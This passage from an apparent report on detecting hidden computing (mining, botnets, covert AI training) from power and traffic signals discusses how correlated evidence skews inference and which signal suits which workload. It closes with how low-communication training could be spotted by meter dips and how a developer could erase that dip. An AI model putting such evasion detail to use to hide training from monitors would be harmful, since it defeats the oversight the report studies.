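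This result depends heavily on the two signals being independent. An electric car charger uses a lot of power and may also contact its manufacturer's server at regular intervals. Suppose 40% of the innocent households with high power use also show the traffic pattern, instead of 1%. Once the investigator has counted the power evidence, the traffic evidence multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The combined ratio falls to 240 and the probability to 2.3%. The correct calculation uses the second signal's probabilities among sites that already show the first.

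Participants' signals can also be related, because an operator careful enough to limit power use is probably careful enough to use a VPN. In the example, 40% of participants show no power signal and 20% show no traffic signal. If the two were independent, 8% would show neither, but the share rises to 20% if everyone who hides their traffic also hides their power use. An investigator who treats the absence of both signals as strong evidence of innocence would then clear the most careful operators too readily.

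Someone with access to the machine can check for both computing and communication directly. *“挖矿”排查处置方法*, Renmin University of China's 2021 guidance on mining malware, tells computer owners to look for processor use above 90% together with logs of many outgoing connections. The guidance is practical advice, not an experiment, and gives no error rates. Processor use is also only an indirect measure of power use. None of the mining studies described above measured electricity, so they cannot show how often traffic and power signals would fail on the same machines.

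In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya argues from theory that a developer might mask any one sign of large-scale AI training, such as power, cooling or network traffic, but would struggle to mask them all. The argument is strongest for very large sites. It also assumes that someone can combine the evidence. A power company identifies customers by meter and an internet provider by account, so they would have to match records by street address. Doing so would strengthen the privacy objection to bulk monitoring.

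### Which signal suits which workload

The better signal depends on how much power each site uses and on whether its contacts are recognisable.

| Workload | Better signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large mine or AI data centre on the grid | Energy | Megawatts at one site, whatever its traffic |
| A few machines in an institution, using a public pool | Traffic | Power disappears in the building's total; the pool is on a list |
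| Mining at home through a VPN | Energy | The pool's address is hidden; constant power use is not |
| Search for an encryption key, loaded in advance | Energy | Almost no traffic |
| Botnet that relays traffic or sends spam | Traffic | Hardly any computing |
| Mining malware on scattered home computers | Traffic | Each computer adds at most a few hundred watts |
| Low-communication training at small business sites | Neither alone | Both signals are ordinary for a business |

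Low-communication training is the hardest of these cases. A Covenant-72B peer with eight B200 chips would draw around 14 kilowatts and average about 210 megabits per second of traffic, and many businesses exceed both. However, the chips compute for 20 minutes and then largely wait for 70 seconds while the updates travel, so power should dip just as traffic rises. On a meter that records a total every half hour, the dip would appear as a change of a few per cent at most. A meter that took readings every few seconds could show it, and the same dips at several sites would link them through their electricity use as well as their traffic. A developer could remove the dip by letting the chips continue training during the exchange, as Streaming DiLoCo does.
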